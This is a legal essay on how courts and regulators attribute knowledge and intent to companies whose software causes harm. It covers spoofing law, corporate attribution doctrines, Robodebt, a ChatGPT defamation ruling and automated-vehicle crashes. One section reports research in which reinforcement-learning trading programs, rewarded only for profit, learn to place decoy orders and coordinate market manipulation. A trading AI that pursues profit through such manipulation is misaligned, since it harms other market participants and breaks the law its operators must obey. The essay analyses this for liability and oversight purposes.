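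In the civil case, the federal futures regulator proposed in August 2020 to drop its claims against Thakkar himself, but a proposed settlement with his company included a finding that the company had known about Sarao's plan. Like the RealPage settlements, the settlement is weak evidence of what a court would have decided.

### Europe looks first at the effect

The EU and the UK have no separate offence of spoofing. Authorities treat it as market manipulation, as *Order and trade data analysis in recent spoofing investigations* (2024) explains. The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation. The UK has kept its own version since leaving the EU.

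Article 12 covers any order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. That provision does not mention intention, although the article's rule against spreading false information through the media applies only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. Article 12 also names algorithmic and high-frequency strategies, whose orders can be manipulative if they disrupt a trading venue, make genuine orders harder to identify or create a misleading signal.

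A trader has a defence if he establishes both that he acted for legitimate reasons and that he followed a market practice a regulator has formally accepted.

Intent still matters. The Regulation prohibits attempted manipulation, and it is hard to say what someone attempted without knowing their aim. When a company manipulates the market, individuals who took part in the decision can also be liable. A separate 2014 directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional.

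Even the basic rule depends on something close to intent. An order to sell 184 contracts signals that somebody wants to sell 184 contracts. The signal is false if the trader never wanted to sell, but not if he wanted to and changed his mind a second later. An authority therefore needs to know what the order was for, but it can learn this from the program without asking what anybody was thinking. If the program's rules ensure that its large orders almost never trade, those orders mislead the market whatever the programmer believed. The European rule is therefore easier to apply than the American one when no programmer wrote the program's rules.

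### A program that discovers the decoy

Researchers have studied whether a trading program could learn to spoof when its developers asked only for profit. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, modelled traders who spoof using reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods. Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, asked when a market-maker's program would learn the tactic by itself. García Arenas (2025) gives the fullest account in his Oxford thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*.

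The tactic works because traders watch the balance between orders to buy and orders to sell:

imbalance = (shares wanted at the best buying price − shares offered at the best selling price) ÷ (total of the two)

If there are 200 shares on each side, the imbalance is 0. A new order to buy 600 shares raises it to 0.6, which the thesis calls "buy-heavy". In Nasdaq data for April 2023, an offer to sell Apple shares at the best price had a 12.9% chance of filling within one second when the two sides were roughly balanced, and 19.1% when the market was buy-heavy.

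The program in the model earns money by buying and selling at the best available prices, and pays a penalty for holding a large position. It can place only ordinary orders, and none of its permitted actions is manipulative by itself. If it holds too many shares, it can offer them for sale now, or it can first place a large buy order, wait for the market to respond, and then offer its shares with a better chance of selling them. The risk is that someone fills the large order, leaving the program with even more shares.

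For all six stocks that García Arenas examined, the most profitable strategy included this sequence within some range of penalties for holding shares. The sequence was worth doing more often when the penalty was smaller, and was less attractive when the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower. When two market-makers both used learning programs, the programs could learn to coordinate their manipulation.

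García Arenas uses the word "spoofing" only for situations in which the program did better if the large order did not fill. In other situations, the program stood to gain if the order filled, because it could quickly resell the shares at a profit.

These results describe the best strategy in a mathematical model, not the behaviour of a program trading real money. They also assume that a trader's own large order influences others in the same way as an ordinary imbalance. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the industry standards body FMSB, calls the use of more advanced AI in financial markets "relatively nascent". But the model does not depend on a particular learning method, so any program that became good enough at this task under these conditions should find the same strategy.

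### What investigators could still learn from the design

If such a program spoofed a real market, its trading records could look like Coscia's, with large orders that rarely filled and small ones that often did. Investigators could determine what a large order was for by checking the program's learned values to see whether it stood to earn more when the order went unfilled. But they would find no cancellation rule that a person had written and no request for a decoy. The developers' instructions, to make money and avoid large positions, would be the same as an honest firm's.

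The choice of goal is therefore weak evidence. A low penalty for holding shares makes manipulation more likely in the model, but a firm may choose a low penalty because it can bear the risk. Test results and warnings are better evidence. If a simulation showed the program placing large orders on the opposite side of the market from the trade it was meant to make, and a manager released it because those orders were profitable, a jury could infer that the manager intended them to be cancelled. As in *Quoine*, what someone learned after the program was written can matter as much as what its developers had in mind.

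The American statute requires an intent to cancel, so carelessness is not enough. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) proposes a way to discourage a program from spoofing during training. A firm that never looked for such a method may be negligent, but it did not intend to cancel anything. A manager who refuses to open a test report is a harder case. Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent by persuading a jury that he wanted the program to spoof.

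A 2025 legal analysis on Mondaq describes a hypothetical small firm that tells its AI agent to maximise returns and obey securities law. Unknown to the firm, the agent's training material includes a pre-2010 version of the US Code, so the agent treats spoofing as legal and does it widely. According to the analysis, nobody at the firm acted knowingly, and prosecutors will probably rely more on civil claims such as negligence until legislatures change the law. The point about knowledge seems right until an exchange first complains, after which the firm would know what its agent was doing.

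### Making firms keep the evidence

European regulators have concentrated on records and testing. In April 2026 the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, warned in *AI in Capital Markets* that a self-learning program might learn that placing buy orders helps it sell, without anyone intending manipulation. The regulator said firms remain fully accountable for such programs. It wants them to record each version of a model, its retraining, any changes to its goal and every human intervention. It also wants supervisors to watch how programs behave in live trading, because later training can weaken a safeguard that worked at first.

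Those records would partly replace Park's testimony. If a program started spoofing after a retraining in March, investigators could see who approved the change, how the program had performed in tests and whether anyone intervened. A complete record could also clear a firm that had tested the program sensibly and stopped it at the first warning.

The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, issued similar but non-binding guidance in February 2026. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that firms should consider testing an algorithm again after changes such as retraining, and that many small adjustments can add up to a material one. A firm that buys its software remains responsible for complying with the trading rules. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* adds that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms'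 decisions.

The European Commission has also drafted new indicators of manipulation that take account of algorithmic trading, with comments due by 14 January 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EC proposes MAR amendments on market manipulation indicators*. Better indicators would help authorities find suspicious orders, but a suspicious pattern does not show who knew about it.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's 2026 survey of future risks discusses the possibility of groups of AI agents that spoof without human involvement. A-Team Insight notes that existing surveillance looks for identifiable people, their messages and their intent. Some firms are poorly prepared even for ordinary algorithms. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that some of the ten trading firms the Authority reviewed in 2025 had no formal procedure for investigating alerts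 about market abuse. If a program at such a firm learned to spoof, the alerts might never reach anyone with the power to stop it. The firm could still be liable under a rule based on the effect of its orders, but in an American criminal court its disorganisation might help the defence.

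## How a company is found to have a state of mind

Disorganisation helps a firm defend itself against a criminal charge only if the prosecution must prove that a particular employee had a guilty mind. Courts and legislatures have developed other ways of deciding what a company knew or intended, and these methods can give opposite answers on the same facts.

Suppose a chain of gyms uses a program to collect membership fees, and for two years the program keeps charging people who have cancelled. Reception staff know that they enter cancellations in one database. An engineer knows that the program takes its list of members from a second database. A clerk at head office knows that nobody has copied anything from the first to the second since a colleague retired. Anyone who knew all three facts would realise that former members were still paying, but nobody knows more than one, and the directors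 know none. A prosecutor wants to charge the chain with knowingly taking money it was not owed.

### One guilty employee

The usual American rule is *respondeat superior*, which the Supreme Court applied in a criminal case in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). A railroad manager had paid secret rebates to a sugar company, although the law required railroads to charge every customer the published rate. The railroad argued that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies by then conducted most business and that the government could not control them effectively by punishing only individuals.

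Federal courts have since applied the rule to crimes generally. A company is guilty if any employee commits the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be very junior, and the company is usually guilty even if he was disobeying its policy.

No employee of the gym chain knew that former members were paying, so nobody committed the crime and the chain is not guilty. In *Catching the corporate conscience*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant objects that the rule can make a company liable because of one "bad apple", even if it took every reasonable step to prevent the harm, while a badly run company escapes liability if nobody in it was individually at fault.

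### Adding up what employees knew

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second employee another part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

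On this approach, the gym chain knew that it was charging former members. But the bank's crime also had to be wilful. The First Circuit accepted that the jury could find wilfulness from evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report. The court did not find it by adding up innocent pieces of information. To prove that the gym chain meant to cheat people, a prosecutor would need similar evidence.

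Other appeals courts have been less willing to combine what different employees know. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a securities fraud case, the Fifth Circuit looked at the state of mind of the officials who made or approved the misleading statement. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to let collective knowledge prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims for government money. It thought that allowing such proof would impose heavy penalties on companies in which nobody knew that a claim was false.

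Automation also makes it harder to combine what different people know. The three facts in the gym case add up to knowledge only because three people hold them. If the chain replaced the clerk and the engineer with software, there might be no one else's knowledge to combine with the third person's.

### Directors and senior managers in England

English criminal law traditionally treats only a company's most senior people as its mind, a rule lawyers call the identification doctrine. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the discounted packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if the offence was due to "another person" and the company had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the shop manager was another person, because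 only the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other senior officers counted as Tesco itself.

The doctrine works reasonably well for a small firm whose owner makes every decision, but badly for a large one. Bant discusses the prosecutions of Barclays traders for manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate. Prosecutors said they could not charge the bank because the people involved were middle-ranking and senior staff, not board members.

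The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the group of people whose crimes can be attributed to an organisation. If a senior manager commits an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, while acting within the scope of her authority, the organisation is guilty too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organising all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the rule to crimes in general.

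A shop manager like Tesco's would probably still be too junior, but the gym chain's head of billing might well qualify. That would not help the prosecutor, because the head of billing did not know about the charges and so committed no crime. The reforms increase the number of people whose crimes can be attributed to a company, but prosecutors must still prove that one of those people committed a crime.

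### Corporate culture in Australia

Under section 12.3 of Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it expressly or tacitly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this by showing that the company had a "corporate culture" that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that it failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or in the relevant part of it.

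The gym chain could therefore be guilty even though nobody knew about the charges. The prosecutor might show that managers rewarded staff for keeping up revenue and told them to ignore billing complaints. Two unconnected databases alone would be much weaker evidence, since a company that generally tried to obey the law could have left them unconnected by mistake.

According to Bant, the provisions have greatly influenced how Australian companies organise compliance but have largely failed to produce convictions. It is unclear what evidence proves a culture, and even less clear how a general attitude, such as caring more about profit than about the rules, amounts to knowledge of a particular fact or an intention to do a particular thing.

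### The college that removed two checks

The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, considered a more specific kind of evidence in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which taught vocational courses online. Under a loan scheme, the government paid students' fees directly to the college, and each student then owed the government the fees plus 20%. Students incurred the debt for each unit of study just after its "census date". A student still enrolled on that date in a A$5,000 unit would owe A$6,000, even if she had never opened the course materials.

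The college recruited through sales agents, some of whom signed up people who were unsuited to the courses or did not realise that they were enrolling. Two checks had limited the damage. College staff telephoned applicants before enrolling them and withdrew students who had shown no sign of studying by the census date. The college removed both checks on 7 September 2015 and operated without them until 18 December. It claimed and kept about A$54 million for unwitting or unsuitable students, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*. The ACCC, the consumer regulator that had sued the college, argued to the court that the college knew before removing the checks that agents were regularly signing up both kinds of student.

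The regulator relied on a statute that prohibits unconscionable conduct in trade, including an unconscionable "system of conduct". A college may lawfully stop telephoning applicants, so the case depended heavily on what the college knew and was trying to achieve. The High Court decided the case together with an appeal by one of the managers, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), and ruled for the regulator in both.

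Justice Gordon found the college's state of mind in its change to the enrolment process. *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (Bant, 2025) quotes her view that "systems are inherently purposive", and that companies "think" and act through them. The college had used two checks to control a known risk. By removing them and keeping everything else, it chose a process that would enrol more of the wrong people and bring in more money. On this reasoning, the college acted knowingly and intentionally, and there was no need to attribute any individual's thoughts to it.

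Justice Edelman reached the same result in separate reasons. He would treat a company as if its system were a natural person with its own intention. Cheong adds in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that Edelman regarded a company's knowledge as sometimes "implicit in a system". Edelman described systems "built with the authority of senior persons controlling the company", whereas Gordon accepted that a system can also grow out of practice.

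The difference between Gordon's and Edelman's approaches could decide the gym case. The directors approved the billing program, but nobody in authority decided to stop copying cancellations. Under Gordon's approach, two years of charging without a check might amount to a practice. Under Edelman's approach, the chain could argue that senior managers had authorised a system in which somebody updated the list. Bant objects that strictly requiring senior approval would reward directors for staying ignorant.

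Two other judges, Steward and Beech-Jones, supported Gordon's reasoning on this point, so four of the seven judges favoured some version of the approach. Bant invented the theory that Gordon cited, so she has an interest in reading the decision broadly, but she accepts that the endorsement was partial and limited to the issues in the case. Unlike most criminal statutes, the statute in this case mentions systems of conduct.

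The case was also easier than the gym case because a person knew what was happening. Blake Wills was chief operating officer of the college's parent company, Site, and acting chief executive of the college for part of the period. The High Court of Australia held that he was liable as an accessory because he knew the essential facts and took part. He did not have to know that the conduct was unconscionable, as Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* points out. The court then attributed his knowledge to Site in the traditional way, so the decision leaves open how it would treat a system whose effects nobody in the company had noticed.

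### Systems intentionality

Bant designed her theory of systems intentionality partly for companies in which nobody had noticed what the company was doing. Companies have no memory of their own, so they rely on procedures to get things done consistently. In Bant's view, these procedures show a company's state of mind in the way that a recipe shows a cook's. A person who follows a cake recipe intends to bake a cake and must know what flour is, even if a food processor does the mixing. If the cook keeps producing pancakes and starts selling them, she is using a pancake recipe, even if the book calls it a cake recipe.

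The table sets out how Bant would find different states of mind and how each might apply to the gym chain.

| State of mind | What shows it | The gym chain |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to act | The company runs the system as designed | It charges everyone on the list every month |
| Intention to cause a result | The system is suited to producing the result, and always or usually does | It charges every member who cancels |
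| Knowledge | The facts that the system needs in order to work, and its obvious consequences | People leave gyms, so an old list will contain former members |
| Recklessness | The company unreasonably carries on despite an obvious risk or repeated harm | It runs for two years without checking the list |
| Mistake | A step in the system failed or somebody left it out | Nobody took over the retired colleague's copying |

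The last row is the chain's best defence. A missed step was a believable explanation in the first month after the colleague retired, but it becomes less convincing with every month in which the chain receives complaints and does nothing.

Bant says that her method requires a court only to interpret the company's system, not to infer anything, because a company has no hidden thoughts. This is closer to *Lucy v. Zehmer*, where the seller's private joke could not change the meaning of what he had signed, than to *Morissette*, where the jury should have inferred the defendant's hidden thoughts from what he did.

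The method is most convincing when a business could not make money otherwise. In a 2005 case, the Australian firm National Exchange sent shareholders unsolicited offers to buy their shares for much less than they were worth. The second page of the offer gave a correct range of values, but 257 people accepted anyway. The court found that the firm had set out to exploit inexperienced owners who would act irrationally. No sensible investor would have accepted, so the plan depended on finding people who did not understand the offer. The rule that cancelled Coscia's large orders once his small one had filled was good evidence for a similar reason.

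Bant's main example of automation is AMP, an Australian financial group that charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice from 2015 to 2019. Its programs deducted the fees until somebody stopped them, and AMP had no working procedure for stopping them when a customer died. Bant argues that a life insurer cannot claim to be unaware that its customers will die. She considers the inference that AMP intended to take the money "irresistible" once it kept doing so after somebody had told it about the problem.

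A court can still find that a company made a genuine error. In a 2022 case about other AMP fees, a judge accepted that a coding error had caused the overcharging, although the company's failure to notice and correct it made its conduct more blameworthy.

### Robodebt

In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant applies the theory to a government. From mid-2016 until May 2020, Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically calculated debts and demanded repayment from people who had received welfare. A person's entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, but the program divided her annual income by 26 and assumed she had earned that amount every fortnight.

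Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting that she had no income. She earned A$13,000 that year, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The program would treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits and would demand some of the money back.

Ministers later said their departments had not told them enough, and senior officials said they had not understood the scheme. Justice Murphy, who heard a class action by welfare recipients, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He thought the recipients could prove that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing".

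On Bant's theory, the Commonwealth of Australia knew, as an organisation, that the scheme was certain to produce false debts. The scheme used averaging to raise debts automatically against welfare recipients, many of whom have unstable incomes. Anyone who considered those features together would see that false debts were certain. The features did not change in four years, so on her theory the Commonwealth knew this from the beginning.

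She is persuasive about the false debts, because the error follows from simple arithmetic and from the reason people claim welfare. The design is weaker evidence on the question that troubled Murphy, which was what the Commonwealth believed about the law. It shows that the Commonwealth was using a bad method, but evidence of that belief would have to come from legal advice and from the officials who read it.

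Bant also argues that the government misstated its purpose when it said that the scheme protected the integrity of the welfare system. The scheme's design does not prove this either, because a government can aim to recover real overpayments while knowing that it will also demand money from people who owe nothing. Such knowledge amounts to intention under *Woollin* but not under the Model Penal Code, and Bant acknowledges that her theory must use the definition in the relevant law.

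A royal commission later found enough evidence against some individuals to justify civil claims or prosecutions. Systems intentionality would not prevent these, because it adds to the traditional rules and leaves individual liability in place.

### Objections to reading a mind from a system

Some critics doubt that anyone can work out a company's state of mind this way. The American scholar Erin Sheley has questioned whether courts should draw inferences about companies as if they were human, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised a similar concern in 2022. Bant replies that a court only interprets the system and assumes nothing about an inner life. This answers the objection, but it gives "intention" a different meaning for companies than for people. The difference matters more in criminal trials than in civil ones, because Bant wants courts to condemn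 companies for deliberate wrongdoing in the same terms as people.

The Law Commission was also concerned about how courts would use the theory to establish the different states of mind that the law requires. Bant answers by pointing to her definitions and to Australian regulators, who have used sales scripts, staff training, bonuses and complaints procedures to prove systems of misconduct. According to Bant, the Commission thought the theory was worth trying in legislation but did not include it among the options it gave the government.

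Bant's treatment of mistakes is harder to accept in criminal law. She would presume that a company meant to do what its system did and leave the company to show otherwise, which conflicts with *Morissette*. A milder version would avoid the conflict by requiring the company only to point to some evidence of a mistake, such as a record of the failed step. The prosecution would then have to disprove the mistake.

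Cheong argues that English courts are already moving towards reasoning about systems, and cites cases on whether a parent company owes a duty of care to people harmed by its subsidiary's operations. Those cases concern negligence, which does not require knowledge or intent. They are evidence that English judges will examine how a corporate group works, but not that judges would convict a company of fraud on the basis of its billing code.

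Intent is harder to establish when software learns its own rules than when a company's engineers write them, because the company can read the written rules in advance. If the gym chain had trained a model to maximise revenue, and the model had learned to delay cancellations by people who rarely check their bank statements, nobody could have read that rule beforehand. Bant would look at the default settings, parameters and other choices people made when setting up the model. These might show that the company wanted revenue and did not build in a limit, which supports recklessness better than an intention to cheat inattentive customers. Her argument from repetition would still apply if the company had seen the pattern in its own accounts and left the model running. It would then be in the same position as AMP after the warning.

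### When a chatbot invents a crime

Most US law is still far from this approach, as shown by the first American judgment for an AI developer in a defamation case over a chatbot's false statement. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), a journalist named Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT on 3 May 2023 to summarise a real lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT answered that the group's founder was suing Mark Walters, a radio host, for embezzling the group's money, and it produced the text of the complaint. No such case existed, and Walters had never worked for the group. He sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in Georgia.

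On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI, the ABA Journal reported. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts", partly because of the warnings he had seen (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). Another was that Walters had not proved damages. The third concerned fault.

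Walters had to show that OpenAI was at least negligent. He argued that it knew ChatGPT made things up and offered it to the public anyway. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge's reply that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every false statement "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which would be strict liability.

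She also held that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, he needed to show that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they were probably false. Walters relied on a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". He compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says that a story may not be true and repeats it anyway. The judge rejected this argument and held that Walters, having failed to prove negligence, had not proved actual malice either.

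Walters's argument resembles Bant's, because he tried to show what OpenAI knew from the known characteristics of its product. The argument fails in defamation because the defendant's state of mind must relate to a particular statement. National Exchange could be liable for exploiting people it had never identified, since its plan depended on such people existing. OpenAI did not need ChatGPT to invent crimes, and knowing that some answers would be wrong did not mean anyone there knew this one was. Even on Bant's theory, Walters would have struggled to prove more than recklessness, because ChatGPT does not usually accuse people of embezzlement and OpenAI had taken steps to reduce errors.

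The gossip comparison would be stronger if Walters had told OpenAI about the statement and ChatGPT had gone on repeating it. He could then have named the employees who knew and asked what they did about it. The ruling came from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

### Treating software as an employee

OpenAI could not have been held liable in *Walters* simply on the theory that ChatGPT knew the story was false and OpenAI was responsible for ChatGPT. *Respondeat superior*, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong, does not apply to software, because American agency law treats a program as its user's tool, not an employee. Even if a program could be an employee, the law does not recognise it as having the state of mind that most serious wrongs require. A bank that replaces a dishonest clerk with a program that does the same thing may therefore reduce its liability.

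In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes that courts treat a company as employing an algorithm if the company substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm caused by the algorithm as if a human employee had caused it. The employer would usually be the firm that runs the software, although a developer that keeps control and takes much of the profit might also qualify.

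Treating a program like an employee has practical advantages. Judges already know how to decide whether somebody was acting within the scope of a job, and a company could not lower its risk just by automating a task. The approach would work well for negligence, where a court can ask whether a careful employee would have done what the program did.

Treating the billing program as an employee would help the prosecutor less in the gym case. The program never received the cancellations, so a human clerk with the same information would have charged the same people in good faith. The chain would have one more innocent employee. No one could argue that the program knew the relevant facts unless it held them, and even then the court would need a test for when a program knows a fact it holds.

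In an earlier article, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis argued that companies use algorithms to remember and decide things, as people use notebooks and maps, so an algorithm can be part of how a company thinks. A jury could then infer the company's state of mind from what the algorithm did, as it would infer a person's from his conduct. If the gym's program had received every cancellation and charged the members anyway, a jury could treat that as evidence that the chain knew they had cancelled. The chain would reply that a coding fault had made the program ignore the cancellations, and the jury would need to know how the program behaved when somebody corrected its data.

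## Automated vehicles: who answers for the driving

Cars record what their sensors detect, so a crash can leave better evidence of what a program registered than a billing error does. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Prosecutors examined whether the person in the driving seat had been watching the road, and no court had to decide whether the car knew the woman was there.

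Engineers rank driving automation from level 0 to level 5, but liability depends mainly on whether a human has to supervise. At level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road and stays ready to brake. At levels 4 and 5, the car drives without supervision, although a level 4 car can do so only in certain places or conditions. Level 3 is an awkward middle case, in which the person may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* discusses whether the Uber car belonged at level 3 or level 4. The classification made little difference to the prosecution, because Uber was paying somebody to watch the road.

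### Two drivers who were meant to be watching

That person was Rafaela Vasquez. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the authorities said she was streaming a television show on a phone and looking down just before the car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing with her bicycle. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program used by Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. In both accounts she was looking away from the road, but in the second her employer's business distracted her.

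Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, endangerment requires recklessness rather than negligence, but the prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant caused a death.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, also reconstructed what the software had done. The software classified Herzberg first as a vehicle, then as a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not calculate that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but a rule meant to prevent false alarms then delayed any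 braking for one second. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on Vasquez instead.

The NTSB concluded that the safety driver's failure to watch the road was the main cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors had already declined to charge the company in 2019, saying they found no basis for criminal liability.

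The federal rule that a company answers for any employee's crime would have made Uber easy to prosecute, but negligent homicide is a state offence. Many states convict a company of a serious crime only if its senior managers committed the crime or recklessly tolerated it. The software's rules suggest that the engineers had overlooked people like Herzberg, which is negligence. The evidence about managers was more troubling. The news site The Information reported in 2018 that, days before the crash, an Uber employee had emailed executives a warning about unsafe testing. Vasquez's lawyer argued that a crash became inevitable once Uber stopped putting a second employee in the car. A prosecutor could have used such evidence to argue recklessness, but that would have been much harder to prove than the case against a driver who was looking down.

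Prosecutors in Los Angeles made a similar choice after a crash in Gardena in December 2019. Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway on Autopilot, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. NHPR describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of a driver using a partially automated system. The charging documents did not mention Autopilot. At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel, but the car's data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

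The driver's hand on the wheel was weak evidence that he was paying attention, because a person can rest a hand there while looking anywhere. It might have helped him if the question had been whether he obeyed Tesla's instructions. Nobody charged Tesla, which had told drivers to supervise the car. To convict the company, prosecutors would have had to show that people there consciously disregarded the risk that drivers wouldn't. A civil jury in Miami later considered a very similar question.

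### What the Miami jury had to find about Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's 45 mph limit for that road and had taken it to 62 mph. The car passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial.

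Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) sets out the jury's decision of 1 August 2025. The jurors put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. They valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. They also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to roughly $243 million.

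Tesla's state of mind was irrelevant to the first sum. The claimants argued that the car's design was defective and its warnings inadequate, and a manufacturer can be liable for those faults no matter how careful it was. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main complaints about the design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention.

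The jurors could award punitive damages only if clear and convincing evidence showed that Tesla had committed intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Misconduct was intentional if Tesla knew its conduct was wrong and very likely to injure someone, and carried on anyway. Gross negligence meant conduct so reckless that it amounted to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's lives or safety. For carmakers, Florida's courts require a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of the money, so most of it depended on what Tesla knew and how it responded.

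In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida explained what could support such a finding. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla's manual said its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee switch it on along a two-lane country road. An expert for the claimants said Tesla had the technology to prevent this. Bloom held that a reasonable jury could conclude that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and maximise profit. The reasoning is similar to that in the case against AMP, which kept charging dead customers after being told about the problem.

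Tesla's records of McGee's driving supported the same conclusion. In three months he had collected 23 "strikeouts", Autopilot's penalty for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. The records show that Tesla had the means to find out how its customers were misusing the product, though they do not prove that any employee read them.

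A state court had taken a different view of similar evidence a few months earlier. In *Tesla v. Banner*, the Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) refused to allow a punitive damages claim by the estate of a man killed in a Tesla with the same kind of features. The court said the record did not support a finding that Tesla knew, or should have known, that the features were likely to kill or seriously injure people. It described the features as state of the art and compliant with industry and regulatory standards.

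Bloom gave two reasons for not following *Banner*: the state court had ruled at an earlier stage, and she had more evidence. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that evidence too weak to begin a claim cannot be enough to win one. This is a good answer to her first reason, so her position depends on the second. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 had all three features the claimants' experts wanted: a limit on where the system works, a camera watching the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. But General Motors had been selling a system with the first two since 2017, so Tesla could be right about this and still have ignored precautions that a competitor had already taken.

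Bloom also limited what the jurors could use to decide on punitive damages. According to Tesla, she ruled out public statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, because McGee had never heard them and they had not caused the crash. She admitted government reports of other Autopilot crashes only to show that Tesla knew about them. That left Tesla's knowledge of earlier crashes, and its response to them, as the main basis for the finding.

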